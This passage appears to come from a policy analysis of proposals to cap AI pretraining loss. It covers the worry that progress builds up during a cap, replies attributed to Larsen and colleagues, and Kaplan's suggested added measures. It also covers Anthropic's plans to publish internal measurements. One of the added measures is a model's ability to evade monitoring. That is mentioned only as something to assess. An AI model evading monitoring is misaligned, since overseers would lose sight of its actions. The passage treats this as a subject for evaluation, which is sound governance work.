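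The last objection is that developers could build up progress they don't use while a limit is in place. A limit on trained models does not stop research on better methods, and Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies would spend the waiting time on that research. Rivals could steal the methods, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit ends. Suppose a limit holds loss at 0.70 for a year, while improvements in methods and available compute lower the achievable loss by 0.049. The next model could then go straight to about 0.65. If OpenAI's sharp fall in loss in 2026 came from such a backlog, it shows what this kind of release looks like on a chart.

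Larsen and colleagues answer that nearly every way of slowing AI down creates a similar buildup. Companies that moved chips from research to other uses could move them back, and companies that delayed releases would have stronger unreleased models. They argue that a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. Developers could also lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers the same problem but prefers caps on compute.

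On balance, Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal as it stands, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki's post does not name one. Despite his objections, Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions make sense because they cover the stages that loss can't reflect. But they are harder to forecast, so a developer would more often learn that it had crossed a limit only after training the model.

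Some of the information needed to judge such limits would also improve outside forecasts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to the internal data. If developers regularly published how they split compute between pretraining and RL, outside forecasters could check one of the conditions that most often fails. At present they usually have to guess whether it holds.
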